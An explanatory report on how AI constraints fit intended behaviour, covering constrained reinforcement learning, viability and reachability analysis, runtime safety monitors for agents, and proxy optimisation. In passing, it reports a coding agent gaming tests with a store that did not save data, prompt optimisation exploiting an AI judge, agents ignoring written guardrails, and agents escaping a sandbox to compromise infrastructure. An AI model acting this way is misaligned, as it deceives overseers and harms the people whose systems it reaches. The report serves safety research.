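# Feasible regions and acceptable behaviour: how closely designed constraints match the outcomes intended

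## What are the feasible and acceptable regions, and how is the gap between them measured?

The feasible region of an AI system is the set of behaviours and outcomes it can bring about with every enforced limit in place. The acceptable region is the set of behaviours and outcomes its designers would accept if they saw and understood them. Designers remove permissions, cap budgets and rule out dangerous states in the hope that the feasible region will sit inside the acceptable one. Usually, some unwanted behaviour stays possible, and some harmless or useful behaviour becomes impossible along with the harmful kind. The gap between the regions consists of both kinds of error.

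*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent's version had six times the throughput and failed none of the correctness tests, but it did not save the data. The values in the benchmark followed a pattern, so the program could work each one out again when asked for it. The program was feasible because the tests allowed it, but no customer would accept it. The specification was incomplete, meaning that it left out something the designers cared about, in this case the requirement that the store save the data clients put in it. Krentsel and colleagues admit they would not have thought to write down that requirement either.

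### What makes a behaviour feasible

Researchers mostly work with policies, which are rules for what a system does in each situation, rather than single actions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the standard version for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and numerical reward. There, a policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. If Π is the set of policies under consideration and f(π) is a number that is positive when policy π exceeds the limit, the feasible policies are those in Π with f(π) ≤ 0. Training aims to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward.

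The survey covers seven common ways of writing f. A limit on the average, a limit on the probability of any violation and a limit that must hold with certainty allow different policies. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example in which a system can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends both the reward and the damage. Under a hard limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is 5 on every run. Under an average limit of 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. The damage then averages 5, but the chance of going left at least six times is (5/6)^6, so about one run in three exceeds 5 units, while one in six does no damage. A designer who meant "never more than 5" but wrote "5 on average" would have allowed this second policy, even though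 it can break the intended limit.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its guarantee applies to the average over runs and does not cover every individual run. It also notes that, in practice, the expected cost can only be estimated from a finite number of runs.

A constraint can also exclude acceptable policies. Limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state are hard to optimise directly, so some researchers limit the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states instead. Wachi and colleagues note that this number is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit, so using the same ceiling for it is safe but stricter. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe state in one run out of a hundred and then stays there for 50 steps has a 0.01 probability of a visit and an expected 0.5 unsafe steps. It would meet a ceiling of 0.05 on the probability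 but not on the expected number of steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a suitable cost limit can imply the probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent.

All of this concerns how a designer writes down a limit. Whether the limit binds the running system is a separate question, which depends largely on whether the constraint is enforced or only stated.

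An enforced constraint, such as a missing permission, makes an action impossible for the system. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) describes a more thorough arrangement, in which a program can affect the world only by submitting a request to a checking layer, because the programming language provides no other way. The layer checks requests rather than programs because, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide every nontrivial question about what an arbitrary program will do. Checking whether a finite request names an approved resource is easy and always finishes.

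A stated constraint is a limit that a system is instructed or trained to respect but is able to break. *No Attack Required* (2026) examined the written guardrails in agent skills, which are packaged instructions for AI agents, and found that agents violated them with no attacker present. The violated guardrails often used words such as "confirm", "sensitive" and "critical action" without an operational definition. In 10 skills, the security rules were in a late section with a heading like "Important Notes", and agents reached them only after starting the workflow above.

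Only enforced constraints shrink the feasible region. A stated constraint leaves the region unchanged but makes some of the behaviour inside it less likely, perhaps far less likely. In the reinforcement-learning literature, the "feasible policy space" is the set of policies that meet a requirement, but a trained policy may fail to meet it. Unless a filter blocks the offending actions when the system runs, the requirement is closer to a stated constraint than the word "feasible" suggests.

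Whether a constraint is enforced also depends on the actual mechanism, and designers can be wrong about it. Krentsel and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment), reached the internet and compromised production infrastructure. The actual feasible region included internet access, which the designers thought they had excluded.

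### Objectives and optimisers

Within its limits, a system also pursues an objective. In practice, designers give it a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this with a true reward function, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences. This function is too complex to write out exactly, so the system optimises a second function that approximates it.

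An optimiser is any process that searches the feasible region for the option with the highest score on the objective. It need not be a mind or a separate program. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three kinds used with language models: training that adjusts the model's weights, revision of the standing prompt, and best-of-n selection, which draws n candidate answers and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. None of them needs a representation of the scorer's weak spots to drift towards them, because keeping whatever scores well is enough. In one production system that Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rated highly. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was the intended goal, did not change.

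### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

*Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running should be sure of the purpose they put into it. The vocabulary that AI safety researchers now use for the distinction dates largely from September 2018, when Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced the post, which divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. Within specification, Ortega and Maini separated what designers want, what they write and what they get.

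*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains the three levels with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is the hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes, which are for the robot to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the robot is running.

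In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) credit Ortega and Maini with the idea that misspecification is the gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. For a reinforcement-learning system, they take the specification to include the reward function, the training algorithm and the environment the designer supplies, so constraints belong to the design specification as much as goals do. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but misses the intended outcome, as the key-value store did.

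The three specifications map onto the regions fairly well. The acceptable region is the ideal specification treated as a set. The design specification supplies the constraints that bound the feasible region and the objective that ranks what is inside it. The revealed specification is only the part of the feasible region that the system has visited so far. For example, a mug-moving robot may behave impeccably for a year in a room with no cat, but what it would do with a cat in the way is still part of its feasible region.

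Even a carefully written safety rule is also part of the design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that AI systems have a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against it. Such a specification would be very useful, but it would be a record of the acceptable region rather than the region itself. Krentsel and colleagues hold that what stakeholders want has no authoritative recorded form, and that any statement of it is another requirement that may be wrong.

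### Acceptable to whom

"Acceptable" always means acceptable to someone. Kenton and colleagues list several parties whose wants an AI system could be meant to follow: an individual, a group, a company, a country or all of humanity. Krentsel and colleagues define stakeholders by authority, as the humans who have the right to judge the deployed behaviour, resolve trade-offs and revise the requirements. That rule is workable for a software project, but it gives bystanders no say.

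Baum gives an example in which Peter asks his AI assistant to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary, and two confirmation emails arrive. The outcome is just what he wanted, but the assistant might have got the table by bribing the staff or threatening the shift manager. Baum separates the outcome from its execution, and both from the constituency, the people whose standards are used to judge them. If Peter hears about the threats and approves, the plan lies inside his acceptable region but outside that of the shift manager, the law and presumably most other diners. They agree on the facts about the assistant but draw the region differently.

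So the size of a gap depends on who defines the acceptable region. In this report, the designers define it. A user, a regulator or a neighbour with other standards would define a different region, with its own gap.

### Two set differences and three measures

Let U be everything the system could do with no constraints, F the feasible region once the constraints are in place, and A the part of U that the designers would accept. The wrongly admitted behaviours are those in F but not in A, written F \ A, and the wrongly excluded ones are those in A but not in F, written A \ F. The constraints fit perfectly when both sets are empty. Krentsel and colleagues would likewise require the permitted behaviours to be exactly those the stakeholders would judge acceptable before anyone could certify that the gap between requirements and intent is closed.

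A single specification can err in both directions at once. *SpecRL* (2026), on the automatic writing of formal specifications for programs, discusses a method that should return the largest number in a list. One flawed specification for it permits any sufficiently large number as the answer, which is too weak. It also demands that the list be non-empty, which is too strong, since the method handles empty lists without trouble. (*SpecRL* compares a specification with what the program in fact does, and makes no claim about what its author wanted, but the geometry is the same.)

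Some kinds of constraint tend to err in one direction because of how they are designed. An allow-list permits only the actions it names, so it wrongly excludes any acceptable behaviour its author forgets, whereas a block-list forbids only the actions it names, so it wrongly admits any unacceptable behaviour its author forgets.

How big is a gap? There are at least three ways to put a number on it, and they can disagree badly.

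The simplest way to measure the gap is to count or weight the behaviours and calculate what fraction of the feasible region F lies in the acceptable region A, and what fraction of A lies in F. In search engine evaluation, these fractions are called precision and recall. Baum's definition of alignment is a measure of this kind, because it treats a system as more aligned when a larger proportion of its behaviour meets a given standard.

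A second measure is the probability that the system, acting by its own policy, does something in F \ A. It measures how often bad behaviour happens rather than how much is possible. Stated constraints can affect this probability but not the share. Designers usually estimate the probability from test runs, which cannot rule out failures rarer than some statistical limit.

Another measure of the gap is the worst case, the greatest harm that any single member of F \ A could do. One disastrous option determines this value, even if that option is rare and surrounded by many harmless ones.

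### A thousand plans

Suppose a system could carry out 1,000 different plans, and its designers would accept 700 of them. The constraints allow 650, of which 640 are acceptable.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted by the constraints | 640 | 10 | 650 |
| Shut out by the constraints | 60 | 290 | 350 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The constraints wrongly admit 10 plans and wrongly exclude 60. Of the 650 plans they admit, 640 (98.5%) are acceptable, so if the system picked an admitted plan at random, it would pick an unacceptable one 1.5% of the time. The constraints admit 640 of the 700 acceptable plans (91.4%) and block 290 of the 300 unacceptable ones.

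If an optimiser chooses the plan instead, and its proxy objective happens to rank one of the ten bad plans first, it will pick that plan every time. The probability of an unacceptable plan then rises from 1.5% to 100%, even though the table is unchanged.

The change can also be gradual. Suppose the optimiser is a best-of-n selector that draws n plans at random from the 650, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns the top-ranked bad plan whenever it draws that plan, which has probability 1 − (649/650)^n. That is 0.15% for a single draw, 14% for 100 draws, 63% for 650 and 99% for 3,000. Spending more computing power on selection is enough to make a rare error almost certain. Wahi calls the general phenomenon amplification, where an error that is rare in the base model becomes common once something selects on the score.

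The share of allowed plans that are unacceptable can also overstate the risk. If a second set of constraints admits 400 plans, 100 of them unacceptable, a random choice goes wrong 25% of the time, but an optimiser whose objective ranks an acceptable plan first never does. By share, the second design is much worse than the first, yet with these particular objectives it is the only one that works. Risk also depends on which plans the objective favours, how hard the system searches, and how much harm the bad plans would do. If nine of the ten bad plans in the first design waste an afternoon and the tenth wipes the customer records, "ten plans out of 650" is nearly useless as a description of the danger.

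The table's counts are less reliable than they look because they depend on what someone decided to count as one plan. If each of the ten bad plans came in 65 trivial variants and each good plan in only one, the constraints would admit 650 bad plans and 640 good ones, and the acceptable share would fall from 98.5% to just under half without any change to the system. The figures also depend on who judges the plans. If a regulator objected to 40 of the 640 plans that the designers like, the acceptable share under the same constraints would be 600/650, or 92.3%.

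An exact maximiser always picks the output its proxy scores highest, but training by small gradient steps does not maximise exactly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that if a proxy mis-scores only outputs that are sufficiently improbable at the start of training, the trained policy stays close to the one the true reward would have produced. The gradient scales each output's contribution by its current probability, so an output the model almost never produces has almost no effect on training. Some errors even help, because scoring a mediocre output too low can stop training from getting stuck on it.

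This limits the lesson of the thousand plans, but how reassuring it is depends on the numbers. In the theorem of Shang and colleagues, the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time. One example uses rewards on their −1 to 1 scale with the largest possible error, output features of length one, and one unit of the theorem's training time. In that case, the theorem guarantees that every probability stays within 5 percentage points of where the true reward would have put it only if the mis-scored outputs begin with a combined probability of at most about two in a million. Ten plans out of 650 begin at 1.5%, and at that level the guarantee covers only about the first 12% of the training time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so more probable errors may also be harmless. The proof covers only a simplified model with a single input and exact gradients,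 but it does show that any estimate of risk should account for the training method.

### When an omission matters

If share is a poor guide, designers need some other test of whether a hole in their specification is worth worrying about. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, supply one that is short enough to write on a card. Let Π be the finite set of feasible policies, Π_H the subset that is acceptable under the stated human and safety criteria, and G_S the score that each policy gets under the specification. An omission matters when

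argmax G_S over Π ⊄ Π_H

that is, when at least one of the policies with the highest specified score lies outside the acceptable set. In the first thousand-plan case the condition holds, because the top-scoring plan is one of the bad ten. With the sloppier constraints it fails, for all their hundred bad plans.

The criterion deliberately does not require a specification's scores to match those of the human objective. Let G_H be the score a policy deserves by the human objective, and G_S the score the specification gives it. If G_S is G_H doubled with ten points added, the scores differ, but they rank all policies identically and so select the same one. A difference between the two scores therefore does not by itself show that the specification fails the criterion. Neither does incompleteness, since a specification may omit many things its designers care about and still rank an acceptable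 policy highest.

The criterion identifies a possible defect, and Sienicki and Sienicki are careful not to call it a forecast. Suppose twenty policies tie for first place and one of them is unacceptable. The criterion is met, even though a random tie-break would choose the unacceptable policy only 5% of the time. A permission check might still block that policy, and a learned policy may not maximise the specified score.

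Sienicki and Sienicki prove a partial result that lets a designer show, in some cases, that the condition fails without checking every policy. Suppose the two scores share a common scale and never differ by more than ε on any feasible policy. Let π_S be the policy the specification ranks first and π_H the one that is truly best. Then G_H(π_H) ≤ G_S(π_H) + ε ≤ G_S(π_S) + ε ≤ G_H(π_S) + 2ε, where the second step holds because π_S has the top specified score. The true score of the optimiser's choice is therefore at most 2ε below that of the best feasible policy. For example, if scores run from 0 to 100, the two never differ by more than 3, and the best feasible policy has a true score of 90, then the chosen policy has a true score of at least 84, which is acceptable if the threshold is 80.

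The difficulty is that the error bound must hold for "any feasible policy". An error of 3 points across the policies somebody has tested is a much weaker result, because the optimiser searches untested ones too. G_H must also include everything that matters. If the human score omits a critical constraint, a policy can come within 2ε of the best and still be intolerable.

Another of their results is that enlarging the set of feasible policies, with everything else held fixed, can never lower the best attainable score. Applied to G_S, this means that lifting a constraint always looks harmless or beneficial if judged only by the specified score, even when the newly allowed policy that scores best is disastrous. The theorems on missing constraints address how much the designers can lose in such a case.

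The criterion also covers only one side of the gap. Sienicki and Sienicki define Π_H as a subset of the feasible policies, which leaves out the 60 acceptable plans that the constraints exclude. A system whose constraints left only one plan, an acceptable one, would pass however little that plan was worth. Suppose the best of all 700 acceptable plans is worth 95 to the designers but is among the 60 excluded, and the best acceptable plan still available is worth 70. An optimiser that picks the plan worth 70 satisfies the criterion, but the designers are 25 points worse off than they would be with the best plan.

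## Why can a system that obeys every limit now still be bound to break one later?

Each of the thousand plans was a complete course of action, so a designer could judge it from beginning to end. The limits on a running system usually apply only to its present state or its next action, and a state can satisfy them even if every course of action from there leads to a violation.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and its only limit is that it must not hit the wall. Its brakes can slow it by at most a m/s², so at speed v it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. It can avoid the wall only if its distance d from the wall satisfies d ≥ v²/2a. At 20 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s², that means 40 m. A car doing 20 m/s at 30 m from the wall is obeying its limit, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

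Across all distances from 0 to 100 m and all speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, counted equally, a collision is already unavoidable in 30% of the states that meet the "no collision" limit. (The area under the curve d = v²/10 is 900, out of 3,000.) A constraint that acts only at the wall cannot help, because blocking any action at that point would not stop the car. The constraint has to act on speed and braking earlier, while the car can still stop in time.

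### Viable regions, reachable tubes and barrier functions

The viable region is the set of states from which a system can keep within its limits indefinitely. Control theorists call it the viability kernel, a term that *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) credits to a 1991 work by Aubin. *VBOC* (2023), which approximates the region for a robot arm, gives a definition that comes to this, where X is the set of states that meet the limits now:

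K = {x₀ ∈ X : some sequence of allowed actions keeps x₁, x₂, x₃, … in X for ever}

One good sequence is enough, whether or not the system would actually choose it.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes how a designer can find K when the list of states is finite. The procedure starts with every pair of a state and an action that does not fail at once. It removes each pair that leads to a state with no remaining action, and repeats this until no more pairs can be removed. If the car moves in steps of a tenth of a second, each round works back another tenth of a second from impact with the wall, so it takes about twenty rounds to rule out the state with the car at 30 m.

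The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the system cannot avoid failure within some time T, whatever it does. Let ℓ(x) be the margin by which state x keeps clear of failure, negative once failure has happened. Then the tube is

B = {x : max over controls of [min over 0 ≤ τ ≤ T of ℓ(x(τ))] < 0}

The expression before the "< 0" is the smallest margin the system will ever have under the best possible control. For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall, the best control is full braking, and the value is d − v²/2a. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the value is −10 m, so the car needs 10 m more than it has to stop. As *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) sets out, this one function therefore defines both the safe set, where its value is zero or more, and the tube, where its value is negative. If T is long enough, the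 tube contains every state from which the system must eventually break a limit, and the remaining states form the viable region.

Many versions add a disturbance, such as wind or a pursuing vehicle, and count a state as doomed if the worst disturbance can force a failure despite the best control. Terminology also varies. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, use "backward reachable tube" for the states from which a car can reach its target without a violation, so in their paper the states inside the tube are the safe ones.

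A control barrier function turns the boundary into a rule for choosing actions. It is a function h that is zero or positive on a set of states the designer wants to stay in, and for which every state in the set has some allowed action u with

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant (the general definition allows other increasing functions of h). The system may use up its reserve no faster than in proportion to what is left, and the reserve may not fall any further once it reaches zero.

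For the car, the reserve is h = d − v²/2a. If the driver brakes at strength b, the reserve shrinks at a rate of v(1 − b/a). Suppose α is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. At 60 m from the wall the reserve is 20 m, and the rule requires no braking. At 50 m it requires 2.5 m/s², half the available braking, and at 40 m it requires all of it. A program that enforces this rule does not intervene until the reserve runs low, and then takes over gradually. The program depends on an accurate value for a, the true strength of the brakes.

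### Inner and outer approximations

Designers rarely know such numbers exactly. Here is what happens to the car's region when a designer assumes the wrong braking strength.

| Braking assumed | Distance required at 20 m/s | States ruled out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 37% | 7% of all states wrongly excluded |
| 5 m/s² (true) | 40 m | 30% | none |
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 25% | 5% of all states wrongly admitted |

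The consequences differ even though the percentages look similar. The cautious designer rules out about a tenth of the states the car could safely use, so the car takes somewhat longer to travel. The optimistic designer lets a car travel at 20 m/s only 35 m from the wall, and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

An inner approximation lies wholly inside the viable region, so its only possible error is to exclude viable states, as the 4 m/s² rule does. The 6 m/s² rule is an outer approximation, which contains the whole viable region and can err only by admitting states that are not viable.

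*Ecosystem Viable Yields* gives a general way to get each kind. A set of acceptable states is an inner approximation if the system always has an action that keeps it in the set. Cars going no faster than 10 m/s and keeping at least two seconds from the wall form such a set, because they can always stay in it by braking fully. This set covers 30% of the states, while 70% are viable. Parked cars form another such set, which is perfectly safe, but a car that stays in it can't go anywhere.

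Checking for failure only up to a fixed time gives an outer approximation of the set of states from which failure can be avoided, so it can include states where failure is inevitable. A one-second check would pass the car at 30 m, even though it cannot stop in time, because after a second of full braking it is still 12.5 m from the wall.

A computed safe region may include some unsafe states and leave out some safe ones. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that the usual algorithms divide the state space into a grid and guarantee the right answer only as the grid becomes infinitely fine. On a finite grid, they may label unsafe states safe. At every resolution, the paper's own method overestimates the set of states from which a violation is unavoidable, so it may reject safe states but doesn't accept unsafe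 ones. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) gets a similar guarantee by treating the grid's rounding error as a disturbance working against the car, and accepting a cell only if every point in it is viable.

### The cost of more variables

The car has two state variables, distance and speed, but a drone may have a dozen. The size of a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that this limits the classical method to systems with few of them. With 100 grid points per variable, the car needs 10,000 stored values, a system with six variables needs a trillion, and one with ten needs 10²⁰.

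Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to approximate the value function without a grid, using an equation that the true function must satisfy at every state. If the worst moment is now, the value equals the present margin. If the worst moment lies ahead, the value stays constant while the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. Training samples states and times at random and penalises the network where its output violates this equation.

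In *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of their learned tube on a pursuit game. With two state variables, the game was small enough to solve on a grid, and the tube's volume was off by 0.11%. The versions with 10 and 50 variables had no grid solution for comparison, so the researchers drew 2,048 random starting states for each and let the learned function choose both sides' moves. With 10 variables, 99.1% of the states it labelled safe stayed safe, and 94.7% of those it labelled bound to fail did fail. With 50 variables, the figures were 96.4% and 85.4%.

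The 50-variable network therefore seems to admit some doomed states and exclude a larger number of safe ones. But this test checks only whether the labels are consistent with the simulated outcomes, and a learned pursuer that plays badly will let doomed states survive. The real share of doomed states among those labelled safe could therefore be higher than 3.6%.

In an experiment with a simulated drone in wind, the network predicted that the drone could reach its target safely from 922 of the starting states, and 71 of those runs (7.7%) ended in a crash. Adding a safety margin by excluding the 97 states whose predicted value was close to zero lowers the crash rate to 3.3%, but it also excludes 46 states from which the drone had reached the target.

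*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) compares four learning methods on five problems with 2 to 40 variables. Each score is the number of states both predicted and found to be safe, divided by the number either predicted or found to be safe. The best method on each problem scored between 0.96 and 0.99, so high dimension alone no longer rules out a good approximation. No method was consistently best. Park and Tu's own method scored 0.99 on the 40-variable problem but 0.74 on a seven-variable model racing car, where a rival method scored 0.96. A plainly trained network scored zero on the 40-variable problem because it labelled no safe state correctly.

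Their tables also report "precision", but the formula they give is for recall, the share of safe states that the network correctly labels safe. It does not measure how many doomed states the network also labels safe. The overlap implies that about 1% of the states their method labels safe in the 40-variable problem are actually unsafe.

### The region also depends on the policy

In Park and Tu's comparison, a starting state counts as safe if the network's controller avoids failure from it. On the model racing car, one method's controller avoided failure from 82% of the starting states and another's from 72%. The car and the track were the same, so for at least 10% of the starting states, the second controller failed when failure was avoidable.

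Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, define the two sets that this comparison needs. Their safe set contains the states that meet every constraint now. Their policy-dependent feasible set contains the states from which a particular policy π goes on meeting them:

X_feas(π) = {x : starting from x and following π, the system stays in the safe set for ever with probability 1}

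This is a set of states, unlike the feasible region of behaviours. The viable region contains every state from which some policy would succeed, whereas this set contains only those from which π does. Suppose a driver never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², which is half of what the car can do. That driver needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s and is doomed from 50% of the states in the example, although the car is doomed from only 30%. In the 20% that make up the difference, a driver who used the full brakes could still stop in time.

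Hao and colleagues used almost the same car as a test. They traced the boundary by simulating maximum braking from a dense grid of states, and the region it encloses contains the feasible set of every policy. They then trained a function to estimate a policy's long-run risk from experience alone. In its simplest form, the function equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is slightly below 1. It is zero only if no violation ever occurs. With γ = 0.99, a crash 20 steps away gives 0.82 and one 200 steps away gives 0.13.

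The learned boundary followed the true one over most of the state space but deviated where the system had explored little. The formula also has a weakness in practice, because a trained network does not output exact zeros on safe states. Hao and colleagues therefore accept any state with a sufficiently small value. In the simple form of the formula, a cut-off of 0.05 would accept states that fail about 300 steps later, so the accepted region is an outer approximation of the safe one.

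They also trained five policies, each with a different method, and ran each from the same 15 starting states. The policy trained with their method stopped in time from all 15, at an average cost 1.05% above the best possible. One trained with an older method also always stopped, but its cost was 39% above the best possible. Each of the other three hit the obstacle from at least one start. On four harder simulated tasks, their method still broke the limits in 0.3% to 4.9% of episodes, so its guarantees, which assume exact gradients, do not ensure that the system stays in the feasible set.

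One remedy is to hand control to a different policy when a violation seems likely. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy to do the job and a recovery policy to get away from danger. A learned critic estimates the chance of a future violation after each proposed action, and the recovery policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. The boundary then depends on both policies, the threshold and the critic's errors. The critic learns partly from recorded violations, so its training data must include some.

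### Systems with no equations of motion

A language-model agent can make a later violation unavoidable while still obeying every limit. Suppose a shopping assistant must keep its user's balance above $1,000. The balance is $1,500, no income will arrive for three months, and the assistant signs a non-cancellable contract for $200 a month. The assistant is within its limit when it signs, but the payments will reduce the balance to $1,300, then $1,100, then $900 in the third month.

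In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply almost the same definition of the viable region to such agents. A state is the agent's internal summary of what it has recently seen and done, and it is safe if some policy can avoid a specified set of failures in the world from then on. They use reinforcement learning in simulators to train a monitor, which estimates whether an action will leave the safe set, and a fallback policy, which supplies a replacement action. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, they report that the monitor detected danger more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels, with no loss of task performance.

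This is an estimate rather than a proof, and it can be no more accurate than the agent's model of the world. If that model omits the ice on the road, the agent may already be bound to break a limit in a state that its monitor scores as safe.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, do offer a proof, under stricter assumptions. Engineers describe the agent's situation by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it can write files or is inside a protected directory. A filter lists the tool calls the agent may make in each situation s. The highest possible risk of irreversible harm within k calls is then

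R_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) R_{k−1}(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is 1 wherever harm has occurred. Nobody knows these probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and use the worst values the logs do not rule out.

The maximum here covers everything the filter permits, so the bound holds for every controller behind the filter, including a hostile one. This condition is stricter than viability, which requires only one good policy, and it lets an operator replace the language model without repeating the calculation. In the reported tests, seven controllers caused no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes.

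The proof has several requirements that the car's equation did not. The chosen facts must capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei allow for some error here, but its effect on the risk bound grows with the length of the task. If history can shift the outcome probabilities by 0.01 in total, the bound for a 20-call task can rise by 0.1. Engineers must also list every possible result of each call, and the guarantee fails if they leave one out. A log is informative only about actions that somebody has tried often enough, whereas the formula v²/2a gives a stopping distance even for speeds at which nobody has driven the car.

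Their most important assumption is that the agent can always stop safely by handing over to a human. If that is true, harm can be avoided from any state until it occurs, and the problem of the braking car disappears. The assumption may well be true of an agent that is reading files, but it is false of the assistant that has signed the contract and, in an example from Pandya and colleagues, of an agent that refuses to steer a car approaching an obstacle at speed. Designers of such systems need a fallback that takes action, and they have to know how early it must start.

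Each of these calculations also takes the list of failures as given. If the car could steer and hitting the wall were the only listed failure, a state would count as viable even if the car could miss the wall only by mounting the pavement.

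## What does an optimiser do when a constraint is missing?

If the list of failures leaves out mounting the pavement, the car is free to do it, but whether it does depends on its objective. If the objective is a short journey and the pavement is the quickest way round an obstacle, a good enough optimiser will find that route. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) showed in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that when a system optimises a proxy that leaves out some of what people value, their loss can exceed any given amount if the things they value compete for limited resources.

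### Four attributes and one budget

In the model, the world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and people's utility U(s) rises with each of them. The designers give a robot (which stands for any AI system) a proxy for U that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. Physical limits confine the robot to states with C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so once resources run out, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value, b. The robot changes the world gradually from its starting state, staying within these limits throughout, and raises the proxy as far as it can.

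Designers can enforce a higher floor for an attribute they have thought of, so in this model a missing constraint amounts to a floor that is too low.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is their sum. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. The designers included only revenue and engagement in the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

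Suppose that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system raises revenue and engagement equally. (The starting values and the floor are illustrative additions to the paper's example.)

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 4, 4, 5.8, 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
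| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises total value at first, and the system passes through the best possible state, where total value is 20. After that, it gives up more and more diversity and well-being for each unit of revenue and engagement it gains. In the last step, it gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, 2 units in total, for another 0.14 units of revenue and engagement. Total value drops below its starting level only in about the last 1% of the proxy's rise. A designer who watched only the proxy would see it rise throughout and miss the decline in total value.

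### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their floor

The last row of the table is an instance of the paper's Theorem 1, which covers any continuous proxy that rises with every attribute it includes. If the state of the world converges as the robot optimises such a proxy, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. That would increase the proxy score, so the state could not have been the end point.

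Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be bad. If diversity and well-being each had an enforced floor of 5, the same system would end at (5, 5, 5, 5), the outcome its designers want.

Theorem 2 gives the condition for an unlimited loss. It concerns the set of feasible states worth at least u, where u is any level of utility. Roughly, this set is compact (closed and bounded) if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If the set is compact for every u, then a sufficiently low floor on a single unmentioned attribute guarantees that optimising the proxy leads to a utility of u or less, for every incomplete proxy of this kind and every optimisation method. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that a robot can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to at least u.

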